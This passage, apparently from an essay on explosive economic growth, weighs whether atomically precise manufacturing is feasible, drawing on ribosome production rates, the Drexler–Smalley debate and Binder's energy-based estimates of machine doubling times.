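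A bacterial ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, contains about 7,500 amino acids and links about 20 a second, so it can make as much protein as it contains in just over six minutes.

Forethought expects engineers to keep shrinking their machines for this reason and eventually to reach nanotechnology. The most ambitious version is atomically precise manufacturing, in which molecular machines would build products by placing atoms or small molecules exactly where the design specifies. Drexler worked out the physics in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that such a machine's fingers would be too thick to place single atoms, and that the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that molecular machines don't need fingers, since enzymes and ribosomes work without them. Smalley then pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes work in water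 and can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler's examples show that machines can build with molecules, but not that they could make most industrial products.

Even if they could, they would still need energy. Binder argues that nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it over long distances would face the same energy demands as his solar farm and would still take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, the thickness of the solar film would be the main limit, and he can't rule out doubling times of several days. He calculated only the energy needed, not how long such machines would take to build one another.

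Atomically precise manufacturing could remove the wait for new production equipment, which cheaper robots can't do. If the same machines could make almost any product, a company with a new design wouldn't need to wait for moulds, special machines or a plant. It could reach volume production within days, plus the time needed to test the product's durability. But such products would have no equipment or suppliers of their own, so by the test for a new industry they would count as new goods from an existing one, like the quantum dots from Artificial Chemist 2.0.
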